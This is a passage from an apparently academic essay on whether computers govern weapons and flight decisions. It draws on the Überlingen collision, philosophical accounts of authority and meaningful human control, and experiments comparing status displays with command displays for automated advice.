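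That collision happened near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders and other data in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 60 passengers were converging at 36,000 feet. Both received a traffic advisory at 21:34:42. Seven seconds later, a controller working alone in Zurich began telling the Tupolev crew to descend. He finished at 21:34:56, the same second that TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

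The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and pushed the nose down. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The instructor, whom the investigators regarded as the pilot in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction, which ended the discussion. Both aircraft were descending when they collided, 36 seconds after the conflicting advice, and all 71 people on board died.

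A computer can govern a manual act without being connected to the controls. The Boeing captain moved the controls himself, so on the physical test the descent was his decision. But the computer chose the direction, and his airline's manual required him to start the manoeuvre immediately. He was not supposed to ask whether descending was the best idea.

The Tupolev crew worked under different rules. Their manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. It listed the response to a "climb" advisory under the heading "Recommendation to the crew", and the BFU concluded that following it was not mandatory. Yet the same manual prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory. Together, these provisions forbade the crew to descend but did not require them to climb, so they could have complied by staying level. The BFU considered the manual too ambiguous and counted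 the incomplete and partly contradictory international rules on TCAS among the causes of the accident. In practice, the crew gave the controller the authority that the Boeing captain gave the computer. Both crews received the same kind of output, but it was binding in the Boeing because that crew knew and accepted a rule requiring them to follow it.

TCAS governed the Boeing's manoeuvre, even if its authority was borrowed, because people had made its output binding in general and it supplied the content in the particular case. Raz held that a binding directive must at least be presented as someone's view of what people should do. A computer has no views, so one could object that the authority over the Boeing captain belonged to the regulators and the airline that told him to follow TCAS. Similarly, if soldiers have orders to advance when a whistle blows, the whistle doesn't command them.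 But a whistle only marks the moment for something that an officer has already chosen, and no regulator had chosen that the Boeing should descend and the Tupolev climb.

Whether a Phalanx operator is in a similar position depends on the ship's orders. The Navy training manual describes the operator firing after an indication but does not establish that he must. If a standing order permits him to fire on a recommendation, the decision remains his. If it obliges him to fire, he is in the Boeing captain's position. If it forbids him to fire without a recommendation, the computer has authority to keep him from firing but not to make him fire, and the order serves the same function as a wired interlock.

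A navy would find it harder to justify an obligation to fire than an aviation regulator does to justify an obligation to climb. An unnecessary climb usually does little harm, since 35 seconds at 1,500 feet a minute is less than 900 feet, but unnecessary gunfire can kill an aircrew. Two aircraft avoiding a collision also have to move in opposite directions, which gives each pilot a reason to follow the computer even when he trusts his own eyes. A ship defending itself has no other craft to coordinate with. Still, Raz's condition for obedience could well hold for a missile at twice the speed of sound, if the program makes fewer mistakes in the few seconds available than the operator would.

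Even a binding rule can leave some judgement to the person who follows it. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, gives resolution advisories precedence over everything except fundamentals such as the danger of hitting the ground. A naval order could similarly require the operator to fire unless someone had reported a friendly aircraft on that bearing. Raz pointed out that people can recognise a clear mistake without redoing the authority's work. If a long column of figures contains a single decimal fraction, anyone can see that a whole-number total is wrong without adding it up. An operator under orders to obey could likewise reject a recommendation to fire at a helicopter he had just watched take off from his own ship.

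### Whose reasons the shot follows

The reasons test is broader than the others because it includes the people who designed, programmed and deployed the weapon. It comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who proposed in 1998 that to be morally responsible for an action, a person needs "guidance control", which has two parts.

First, the process by which the person decides must respond to reasons. In a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, a person deciding this way must recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help, agree that he ought to go out, and be unable to, so his way of deciding fails this condition. Second, the process must be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing and subliminal persuasion.

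Operator B in the invented example plainly responds to reasons. Operator A is harder to judge. Perhaps none of the 100 wrong prompts came with a visible sign of error, and A would have stopped if someone had shouted that the target was friendly. In that case A's way of deciding does respond to strong reasons, although the record contains no evidence of it. But if training had made the button press so automatic that A would have fired despite the shout, A fails the condition and the computer governs the decision in a strong sense.

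Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply these ideas to the whole arrangement of people and machines. Their first condition, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to follow the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to change when those reasons or the facts change. Their example of failure is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well, but researchers found that it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

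Captain Brindel's worry about harmless low-flying aircraft was of this kind. A program that reacts to speed, height and course will usually be right at sea, because what flies low and fast towards a warship is often a missile. But the reason for firing is that the object is attacking the ship, and its speed and height are only signs of that. Tracking concerns the whole system, including the operator. An operator like B, who refuses when the signs mislead, makes the gun and crew together follow the right reason more closely than the program does alone, while an operator like A adds nothing to the program's performance.

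The second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing, operating or deploying the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a system can fail this condition even when nobody has bad intentions. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine, so no one person meets both requirements. This could easily happen with an advised shot if the engineers know which radar tracks the program tends to get wrong, while the sailor at the console knows only that he will have to answer for what he hits.

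Tracing can also lead back in time. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car when the accident happens, but we blame him because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to pilots who defer to a collision-avoidance system. Before flying, a pilot should check whether the system will let him do what he ought to, or have someone check for him. If he skips the check and the system then prevents him from doing what he ought to, he is responsible because of that omission. If he could not have known, responsibility may go back to the designers, who have a duty not to make such checks unreasonably difficult.

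Under the reasons test, the operator who sees the recommend-fire indication doesn't have to be the person whose reasons the system follows, or the person who understands it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the claim that meaningful control always requires someone to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. A ship could therefore pass their test with a relay in the operator's place, if the program reliably followed the captain's reasons and the captain understood the program. They doubt that existing autonomous weapons could meet the test in a changeable environment, but they leave the possibility open. People can control the gun in this sense while the computer governs the sailor who fires it.

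Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, welcomes that result. He borrows a distinction between a "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon will follow, and a "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that control depends on the policy loop. If people choose the place, the time and the kinds of target with care, the weapon extends their will even when nobody is watching it. Like Horowitz's argument, this is a better defence of automatic mode than of the claim that the operator decides, because a sailor who fires on recommendation did not write the program's criteria for recognising a threat.

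Wood also argues that tracking is too strict a requirement. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, forgetting that a colleague is coming whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason, yet it remains under his control, and any failure is his own. The example does show that we can control things that respond to no moral reasons, but Wood controlled the thermostat without deciding to chill his colleague. Similarly, a crew that fires on a computer's advice can be fully in control of its gun and still fire at something that nobody on board decided to hit.

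*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) considers the person at the end of such a process, using a case from Baum and colleagues. A personnel manager called Herbert rejects a job applicant because accredited software recommended it. The software is biased against Black women, which Herbert has no way of knowing. He can explain why he followed the recommendation but not why the software made it, so he becomes a messenger for the software. On this analysis, Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination, cannot justify it and does not reveal his own values through it. A Phalanx operator who sees only the indication would be a messenger in the same sense, whereas one who can see what kind of object is approaching and why the program classed it as a threat can give his own reasons for the decision.

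Kozlovski raises a further difficulty for any test based on reasons. Even after a person has considered everything, reasons sometimes fail to favour one option over another. Raz's example was a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where neither is better but they are not exactly equal in value. The choice between risking a ship's crew and risking the people in an unidentified aircraft may sometimes be like that. When a program recommends firing in such a case, some threshold in its code settles a question that the reasons left open, and an operator who approves without thinking adopts that threshold as his own.

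### Relying on a machine with good reason

The most serious objection to the counterfactual test is that it gives a score of zero both to an operator who never looks and to one who has looked carefully and concluded that the machine is nearly always right.

The invented example shows how easily the second kind of operator could arise. Suppose an operator studies every target and becomes suspicious of half the wrong prompts and a tenth of the right ones. If 100 of 1,000 prompts are wrong, she doubts 50 wrong ones and 90 right ones. So even when she is suspicious, the prompt is right in 90 of 140 cases, or about 64%. If ignoring a real missile would probably cause the loss of the ship, she may reasonably fire in all 140 cases. She then approves everything, as A does, and her *d* is zero, although she has thought about each shot.

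She differs from A in what would make her refuse. If friendly aircraft were known to be on that bearing, the odds would change and she would hold fire, while A might not notice. The counterfactual test can detect this difference, but only if someone tests her with evidence strong enough to change her mind. She may score low on weak evidence because the console shows her so little, even if she is thinking about the decision.

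She could also have decided earlier to rely on the computer. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" for weapons that act too fast for people, much as patients set out what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would first work with the system in simulations, exercises and trials, slowed down where necessary, until they knew how it behaved. An operator who came to rely on Phalanx after that sort of preparation would have made a real judgement, but about the program and the situations in which it works, not about the object now on the screen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the outcome and can't blame the coin, even though the coin settled it. In the same way, an operator can decide to rely on a computer and so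 let it govern the individual shots.

The counterfactual test cannot be applied to a machine that never errs, because with no wrong prompts, the rate at which an operator refuses them is undefined. The test is almost as uninformative when errors are very rare, because an operator who sees one wrong prompt in a whole career can only have a refusal rate of 0 or 1.

Part of the answer is that the test concerns what an operator is disposed to do. Fischer and Ravizza likewise consider alternative situations to learn about the process that actually led to the act. A navy can plant false recommendations in drills and count how often operators refuse them. The results would need careful interpretation, because sailors who know they are in a drill may look harder for mistakes, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

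If a machine could not err, it would be fair to say that it governed an operator who always followed it, and hard to say what harm that did. We let calculators settle sums in the same way. But a machine with a perfect record so far may still err. After 1,000 recommendations without a mistake, we could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 0.3%, and only in conditions like those in which the gun had been used. A thousand correct recommendations in the open ocean would be a poor guide to how the program behaves in a strait under an airline route.

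## How the wording of the output shapes the decision

Suppose a naval gun's program picks up a fast, low object in a strait under an airline route. The console could show the object's speed and height, the word "hostile", or the word "fire". The radar data are the same in each case, but the operator's job is different. An operator who sees the speed and height has to work out what the object is and whether to shoot at it, while one who sees "fire" only has to decide whether to follow the recommendation.

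### Five kinds of output

An output can report a measurement, label an object, or advise, permit or order a shot. The same track can produce any of these five outputs, depending on what people have added to the sensor data.

| Kind of output | Example | What people must add to the sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Report | "track descending" | A method of measuring the track |
| Label | "hostile" | Criteria for sorting objects into classes |
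| Advice | "recommend fire" | A judgement of how bad a mistaken shot is compared with a missed threat |
| Permission | "clear to fire" | The authority to lift a restriction |
| Order | "fire" | The authority to require the shot |

A status display shows what the system has found, using reports and labels, while a command display shows what to do, using advice or orders. Permission fits neither type because it describes neither the object nor what to do about it. When a controller on the ground tells a pilot "cleared hot", the pilot may release weapons on that pass but can still hold them if the target is no longer in sight. But an operator might easily take a "clear to fire" lamp as encouragement, because navies do not normally clear targets they don't want to hit.

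The difference between a label and a recommendation is easiest to see with some arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that an object is a threat, *M* the loss from failing to shoot at a real threat, and *W* the loss from shooting at something harmless. Assume that a shot always stops a real threat. Holding fire then costs *pM* on average and firing costs (1 − *p*)*W*, so firing is the better choice when

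*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If the designers regard a missed missile as nine times as bad as a mistaken shot, the threshold is 1/10. The program should then recommend firing at an object with a 15% chance of being a missile, even though the object is probably harmless. An operator who takes the recommendation to mean "this is a missile" has misunderstood it. Designers may choose a threshold without doing this calculation, but any program that recommends shots has one, and it reflects somebody's view of how bad a mistaken shot is compared with a missed missile.

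The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes military software as also moving from description towards advice. Its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which comments on a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, gives an example of each. A descriptive output classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. A more ambitious one gives 85% confidence that the vehicle is a threatening enemy tank and recommends striking it with long-range artillery as the best course of action. The 85% applies only to the label, not to whether artillery is the right weapon or who else is near the tank, but a hurried reader could easily take it as the probability that the advice is good.

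Holland Michel argues that when a system merges several analyses into one output, it may leave the user to judge only whether to rely on the system. That judgement gets harder as the system merges more steps. An operator who disagrees with "recommend fire" may disagree about the object's speed, its identity or the acceptable risk, but the output does not show which of these led to the recommendation. The ICRC urges particular caution about tools that recommend actions or make predictions.

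Labels can also convey permission to fire. In the radio code that US aircrews use, "bandit" means an identified enemy aircraft but does not imply permission to fire on it. "Hostile" means an identified enemy that the rules of engagement allow the crew to fire on. A programmer who chose "hostile" over "bandit" because it is a more familiar word for an enemy would be telling these crews that they had permission to fire.

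### Whose advice it is

The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), distinguished the meaning of a sentence from what a speaker does in uttering it and from its effect on the listener. "There is a bull in the field" can be a description of the scenery or a warning to stay out. Austin called these different illocutionary acts, though the words and their meaning are the same. He called bringing about an effect on the listener, such as getting them to stay out of the field, a perlocutionary act.

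John Searle developed Austin's work and classified illocutionary acts partly by their "direction of fit". A report is supposed to match the world, whereas an order is supposed to make the world match it. Searle borrowed an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the man's basket doesn't match the detective's list, the detective has made a mistake in writing, whereas if it doesn't match the shopping list, the man has made a mistake in shopping.

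The wording of an output affects how an operator can check it. If the output is "track descending", a second sensor can show that it is false because the object is climbing. "Fire" is an order, which can be bad but not false, so the operator has to work out what facts would justify it and then check those. "Recommend fire" is similar, since no single observation contradicts it. An operator who sees a helicopter on the thermal camera can immediately reject the label "missile", but if the output is "recommend fire", the operator first has to guess that the program has classified the object as a missile.

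Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can give advice or orders at all. In Searle's account, giving an order requires authority over the listener, and giving advice requires some reason to think that the action would benefit the listener. A program for a naval gun has no rank and no beliefs about what is good for a sailor. Searle also argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding. If he is right, the program is not giving advice, and "recommend fire" must be the advice of the people who built and installed the system.

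A red traffic light is naturally understood as the road authority's way of ordering drivers to stop. Similarly, a navy tells its operators in advance that it recommends firing whenever a target meets certain criteria, and the operators learn from the indication that a target has met those criteria. This account works for a program whose criteria a person has written down and can defend.

Treating the output as the navy's advance advice works less well for machine learning. ICRC contrasts traditional rule-based tools, which always give the same output for the same input, with systems that build their own model from training data. The assumptions that give meaning to the data may then come from the system instead of a programmer. The navy's advice becomes "fire when the model's score is high enough", and perhaps nobody can explain what high-scoring objects have in common. The navy has still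 endorsed the model, presumably after testing it, but that doesn't mean it has endorsed each of the model's outputs.

On the opposing view, the indication counts as advice because operators treat it as advice, it responds to some of the facts a human adviser would consider, and they can follow or ignore it. Insisting that it is not advice because the program has no beliefs may then be pedantic. Much of this dispute need not be settled to decide whether a computer governs a shot, because words can affect a listener even if no speaker means them. A recorded voice shouting "stop" will stop most people. Similarly, operators could fire whenever "fire" appears, whether or not a machine can give orders.

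The dispute matters more for obligation, because a computer's output binds a sailor only if someone with authority has made it binding. If no one has, a sailor who obeys the word "fire" on a console has mistaken its imperative wording for a binding order.

### Commands that report and reports that command

Fighter aircraft provide the standard example of a display whose grammar differs from its role. On the F/A-18 and some other types, the word "SHOOT" appears in the head-up display, the glass panel through which the pilot looks forward. On the usual account, the weapons computer shows it when the radar has locked on to a target within the selected missile's reach. The exact conditions vary with the aircraft and the missile, but they concern geometry and the state of the weapon, not whether the target is an enemy or whether the pilot has permission to attack.

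The "SHOOT" cue is worded as a command, but it means that a missile launched now would have a good chance of reaching the target. When pilots practise against colleagues with simulated missiles, they do not treat the cue as an order to shoot them down.

One way to tell whether an output is a report or an order is to ask what would count as a mistake. If "SHOOT" appears while the target is out of range, the computer has made a mistake. If the cue is correct but the pilot holds fire because the target might be an airliner, nobody has made a mistake, so the cue was a report. If it had been an order, the pilot would have had to explain not firing.

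By this test, the same kind of output can have different roles for different people. In the collision near Überlingen, the computer's advice was binding for the Boeing's crew but not for the Tupolev's. Words that look like commands can be reports. In 1983, the word "launch" on the screen of the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a supposed American launch and did not call for a Soviet one. A label can also work as an order. If a captain's standing order is to engage everything the system marks as hostile, an operator who reads "hostile" has to fire, even though the console shows only a status.

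Phalanx's "recommend fire" is unusually explicit because the verb names the act of recommending. Austin called such verbs performative, since saying "I recommend the fish" is itself a recommendation. A sailor is unlikely to mistake the literal meaning, but the message's role in the decision still depends on the ship's orders and on training. If instructors praise quick shots and criticise every delay, "recommend" will gradually come to mean "fire" to the people they train, whatever the designers intended.

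An investigator therefore could not determine an output's role in the decision to fire from a photograph of the console alone, and would also need the standing orders and the training syllabus. Wording may still influence an operator who has only seconds to respond, and experiments can measure that influence.

### When the machine is wrong

*Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990) reports an early experiment on this question, in which participants in a simulated air-defence task identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. An imperfect aid gave them status information about an aircraft, a recommendation, or both. When the aid was wrong, participants' performance fell more with recommendations than with status information alone.

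Aircraft icing is a more realistic test, with professional participants. Ice on the wings or on the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back of an aircraft, can cause a stall, but the correct responses are nearly opposite. Pilots recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tailplane stall by pulling the nose up and retracting the flaps, so a pilot who gets the diagnosis wrong does something harmful.

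In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two kinds of display on 27 pilots, divided into three groups of nine. The status group's display showed where ice had formed on the plane, the command group's display showed what to do about it, and the baseline group had no aid. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who were developing the icing system the displays were meant for, report that these were commercial pilots and that each flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking caused by ice. Eight approaches had wing ice, eight had tailplane ice and four had none. The aid was right 70% of the time.

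Both displays helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong. A chart in the report by Bragg and colleagues gives the frequency of stalls without separating the two displays:

| Condition | Stall frequency |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Accurate aid | 18% |
| Inaccurate aid | 89% |

The aid lowered the stall rate by 12 percentage points when it was right and raised it by 59 when it was wrong. If the rates apply equally to all approaches, pilots with an aid that was right 70% of the time would stall on 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%, or about 39%, of approaches, compared with 30% without the aid. On the same assumption, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time before it did more good than harm. The true figure could be higher, because pilots might check a more reliable aid less often and so do even worse when it failed.

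The chart does not show whether commands did more harm than status information, but Sarter and Schroeder report that inaccurate information was particularly harmful with command displays, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar. They conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume perfect reliability.

A likely explanation is that the command display removes a step. Bragg and colleagues note that recommending an action saves the crew from working out the response from the diagnosis. Without that step, pilots have less reason to compare the diagnosis with what they feel through the controls. But the status display did not force pilots to think, since to a pilot trained on both kinds of ice, "tailplane" already implies what to do. This may be why wrong status information was harmful too.

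Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied a task closer to a weapons decision in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen participants chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One form of automation organised the relevant information without ranking the options. The other three ranked them and showed, respectively, the whole list, the best few and only the best one. The automation was right 60% of the time in one condition and 80% in the other.

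Correct automation sped up decisions. With the 80% aid, wrong output reduced accuracy more for the three forms that gave advice than for the one that only organised information. With the 60% aid, wrong output reduced accuracy for information and advice alike. The results conflict here because status information did not have a consistent advantage over advice. People who rely on poor enough information make mistakes even though they choose the action themselves.

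Sharkey's scale of human control accepts a program that lists targets for a person to choose among, if the person really deliberates. The ranked lists in this experiment also complicate that scale, because when the 80% aid was wrong, a ranked list did the same kind of harm as a single recommendation. The person has options, but the ranking amounts to advice to take the first one.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments on different degrees of automation and similarly found that failures did the most harm once automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. So there is fairly good evidence that wrong advice usually does more harm than wrong status information. How much more depends on how reliable the aid is and whether people can check it.

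Bragg and colleagues draw a less sweeping conclusion than Sarter and Schroeder do, even though Sarter worked on both papers. They suggest that commands may be better when a pilot has to respond to a problem immediately, even at the risk of some wrong actions. A status display may be better if a wrong action would have very severe consequences or if the pilot has more time. An apparent missile approaching a warship is urgent, which favours a command, but mistakenly firing at an airliner would have very severe consequences, which favours a status display. For a helicopter that hovers for several minutes, both considerations favour a status display.

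### The label "unknown"

An accurate status display can still mislead. Some devices for soldiers send a signal to a person in the rifle's sights. If that person carries a working transponder, it replies and the device shows "friend". If there is no reply, the device shows "unknown". The label is accurate, but an enemy, a civilian and a comrade whose transponder has a flat battery all get it.

The probability that an "unknown" is an enemy depends on who is in the area. Suppose one in five friendly transponders fails and a soldier encounters 100 people, none of them civilians.

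| | 50 friends and 50 enemies | 90 friends and 10 enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Friends shown as "unknown" | 10 | 18 |
| Enemies shown as "unknown" | 50 | 10 |
| Share of "unknowns" who are enemies | 83% | 36% |

The device works equally well in both places. But a soldier who has learned in the first that "unknown" nearly always means an enemy would shoot at more friends than enemies if he fired at every "unknown" in the second.

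Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied this problem in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. Participants in a simulated battle decided whether to shoot at figures, using an aid that gave these two responses. The experimenters told some participants how reliable the "unknown" response was and left others to judge it from experience. Those who were told relied on the response more appropriately. Seeing the aid respond many times was not enough for the others to judge its reliability well.

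A reliability figure given in a briefing soon goes out of date if the mix of people changes. In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) therefore displayed the aid's reliability while participants decided whether to shoot. They showed it as either a pie chart or a mesh of scattered dots, and either together with the target's identity or apart from it. Participants adjusted their reliance on the aid better when one display combined reliability and identity. This makes sense, because somebody aiming a rifle has little time to look at a second symbol and work out what it implies about the first.

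The conceptual design for the icing system also includes a continuously updated display of the system's reliability, and Bragg and colleagues plan further research on helping pilots avoid over-reliance. A combat identification aid can detect whether a reply arrived, but its reliability also depends on how many friends with dead transponders are nearby, which it cannot measure. Someone has to estimate that number, and if the estimate is wrong, the display will still present the resulting reliability figure as if it had been measured.

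### Reasons, confidence and hedged language

A designer who wants to keep advice fast can try to make bad advice easier to recognise, for instance by displaying the reasons for it. But an explanation that only makes advice more persuasive doesn't help an operator tell good recommendations from bad ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

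*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports that greater transparency, meaning that a display shows more of the basis for its advice, helped people use the automation more accurately. Feedback meant to match people's trust to the automation's trustworthiness made no difference, alone or combined with transparency. This suggests that designers should give people something to check in the individual case before trying to change people's general attitude to the machine.

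The two findings are compatible if transparency helps only when people can compare what they see with something they know. "Speed 600 knots, height 20 metres, no transponder reply" is useful to an operator with a camera and a list of friendly flights. A fluent paragraph about why the target is dangerous might be less useful, because its fluency gives the operator nothing to check. The ICRC likewise recommends designing decision-support systems so that users can check outputs against another source.

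Language models make the phrasing of advice a more pressing problem because they can write confidently about anything. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations increased people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right.

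Small changes in grammar can also affect how often people agree with a system. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 participants medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the system less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Their accuracy seems to have improved because they followed fewer wrong answers, though some participants still followed them. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

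This experiment is unusual because it changed the phrasing of the advice but not its substance. It supports the idea that wording has its own effect, though answering a medical question at a desk is very different from deciding whether to fire. The first-person phrase may work because it leads people to imagine a speaker with doubts, although on Searle's view the machine has none. A designer could use that illusion to make operators more careful, but could also make them more obedient by having the machine always sound sure.

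A hedge such as "not certain" improves decisions only if it appears more often on bad recommendations than on good ones, so the program needs some way to detect when it is likely to be wrong. If a naval console added the hedge to every recommendation, operators would learn to ignore it or would refuse recommendations at random, and the shots they still approved would be no more likely to be correct. A program that mistakes an unfamiliar aircraft for a missile may have no way to detect its error, and would then recommend firing without a hedge.

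### From simulators to weapons crews

Like a weapons crew, commercial pilots have trained for emergencies, work from procedures and know that mistakes kill people. But the pilots in the icing experiment could also feel the aircraft shake, which gave them evidence that did not come from the aid. A gun operator gets no such physical cue when a target is misidentified. If the pilots still did so badly when the aid was wrong, an operator who has only the console could do worse.

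Error rates are another difference. The icing aid was wrong 30% of the time, and the targeting aid 20% or 40%. Nobody would keep a naval gun whose recommendations were wrong that often. Experimenters need frequent errors to collect enough data, but these errors also make participants suspicious. An operator who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations and no wrong ones has learned to trust them. The experiments may therefore underestimate how readily a real crew would follow a rare bad recommendation.

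Other differences favour the crew. Sailors can train on one system for years, and good instructors can teach them which harmless objects it tends to misidentify. They also work in teams, so a colleague who knows about a friendly helicopter can speak up, while participants in these experiments mostly worked alone. Sailors may also be in real danger, unlike volunteers in a laboratory. That might make them check more carefully, although it could also make them more afraid to hold fire.

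An enemy may also try to cause errors. The ICRC notes that opposing forces deliberately deceive, which can quickly make training data obsolete. In a typical experiment, the researcher decides when the aid will fail, and the failure is unrelated to the participant's other evidence. But a clever enemy would try to deceive the radar and the operator at the same time. Showing the operator more of the underlying data then protects less than the experiments suggest, because the data may be part of the deception.

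For these reasons, the direction of the results is easier to apply to weapons crews than the numbers are, and the 89% figure cannot be applied to a ship. Wrong advice is likely to mislead a crew more than wrong status information would, because the operator has fewer steps at which to notice a mismatch.

The results also apply less directly to "recommend fire" because the status and command displays in these experiments contained different information. The results therefore concern what the display left out at least as much as how it was phrased. None of the targeting or icing experiments compared "recommend fire" with "fire" while keeping everything else on the console the same. A navy could run that comparison in its own simulators, with trained crews and a few planted errors. It could also test a third version that showed "fast, low, closing, no reply" without "fire" or "recommend fire".

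## How the controls assign the decision

Two ships could show their operators the same recommend-fire indication but give them different decisions to make. On one ship, the operator has a "fire" button, and the gun does not shoot until someone presses it. Engineers call this management by consent. On the other, the operator has a "hold fire" button, and the gun shoots if the operator does nothing, which engineers call management by exception.

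### When nobody presses anything

An operator who has decided in time gets the same result with either button. If she thinks the target is a missile, she presses "fire" on one ship and does not press "hold fire" on the other. The difference between the buttons matters when she has not decided in time, because she is still checking, has looked away or has frozen.

Let *q* be the probability that she reaches a judgement in time, *r* the probability that she then refuses a wrong prompt, and *s* the probability that she then refuses a right one.

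- Under consent, a wrong prompt leads to a shot with probability *q*(1 − *r*), and a real threat goes unengaged with probability 1 − *q*(1 − *s*).
- Under exception, the same two probabilities are 1 − *qr* and *qs*.

Suppose she reaches a judgement in time in 60% of cases, and in those cases refuses half the wrong prompts and a tenth of the right ones.

| | "Fire" button (consent) | "Hold fire" button (exception) |
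|---|---|---|
| Wrong prompts that lead to a shot | 30% | 70% |
| Real threats left unengaged | 46% | 6% |

The operator is equally skilled on both ships. The figures in each row differ by 40 percentage points, which is 1 − *q*, the probability that she is still undecided when time runs out. In those cases the result depends on the default, which the navy chose when it bought the gun or the captain chose when he set the mode. The less time she has, the more often the default determines the result.

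Training can reverse the default without changing the wiring. If instructors teach a crew to press "fire" at every prompt unless they know a reason not to, an undecided sailor will press. Wrong prompts then lead to shots as often as they would under exception, although the ship's documents still describe a human in the loop.

A "hold fire" button also makes it hard to know when to act. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods briefed working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. The participants then worked through simulated incidents together. Controllers found early intervention hard to justify and hard to fit into their workload, while late intervention meant taking over an already worsening situation. Dekker and Woods argue that software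 that flags exceptions does not solve this, because the criterion for stepping in is then built into the software, which typically flags problems too early or too late. Someone with a veto over a gun must make the same choice within seconds and cannot undo a shot.

### Pilots who approved what they had not noticed

Consent seems the better arrangement for preventing mistaken shots, but it protects people only if the person consenting understands the proposal. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions, and every descent contained a hidden conflict. Either the instruction itself combined incompatible goals, or the instruction was sound but the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out incorrectly.

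The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially when short of time. They were particularly bad at noticing when the automation carried out an instruction wrongly, and they missed this most often when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed the failures to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next.

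In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson describes aircraft in which entering a different runway into the flight computer also deletes the stored altitude restrictions. Pilots who have only switched to a parallel runway still need those restrictions, but they often do not check for the deletion because they have no reason to expect it.

The experiment did not compare consent with a veto, so it does not show whether pilots would have done better or worse under exception. *Automation management strategies*, by the same researchers, surveyed 206 airline pilots about both. The pilots strongly preferred consent, and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. For a naval gun these considerations conflict, because the very short time favours exception while the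 highly critical task favours consent. The survey also found that automation had surprised 78.2% of the pilots at some point.

### Twelve seconds, or five

The missile's speed and the timing of the recommend-fire indication determine how much a gun operator can check before consenting. According to NavWeaps, a reference website on naval weapons, Phalanx Block 1 in automatic control ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9,100 metres and engages at about 3,600. The gun's maximum effective range is about 1,490 metres. If the recommend-fire indication in manual mode also appears at 3,600 metres, a missile flying at 300 metres a second, somewhat below the speed of sound, reaches the ship in 3,600 / 300 = 12 seconds. At 680 metres a second, about Mach 2, it takes 5.3 seconds.

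The operator cannot spend all of that time checking. The rounds leave the gun at 1,113 metres a second and slow down in flight, so they need at least 1.3 seconds to travel 1,490 metres. The operator therefore has to fire before the missile comes into effective range if the rounds are to meet it there. The last row of the table assumes that a practised operator needs one second to notice and read the indication and half a second to press the button.

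| Seconds after the indication appears | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 680 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile hits the ship | 12.0 | 5.3 |
| Missile comes into effective range | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Latest moment to fire so that rounds meet it there | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Time left for checking | 4.2 | 0.3 |

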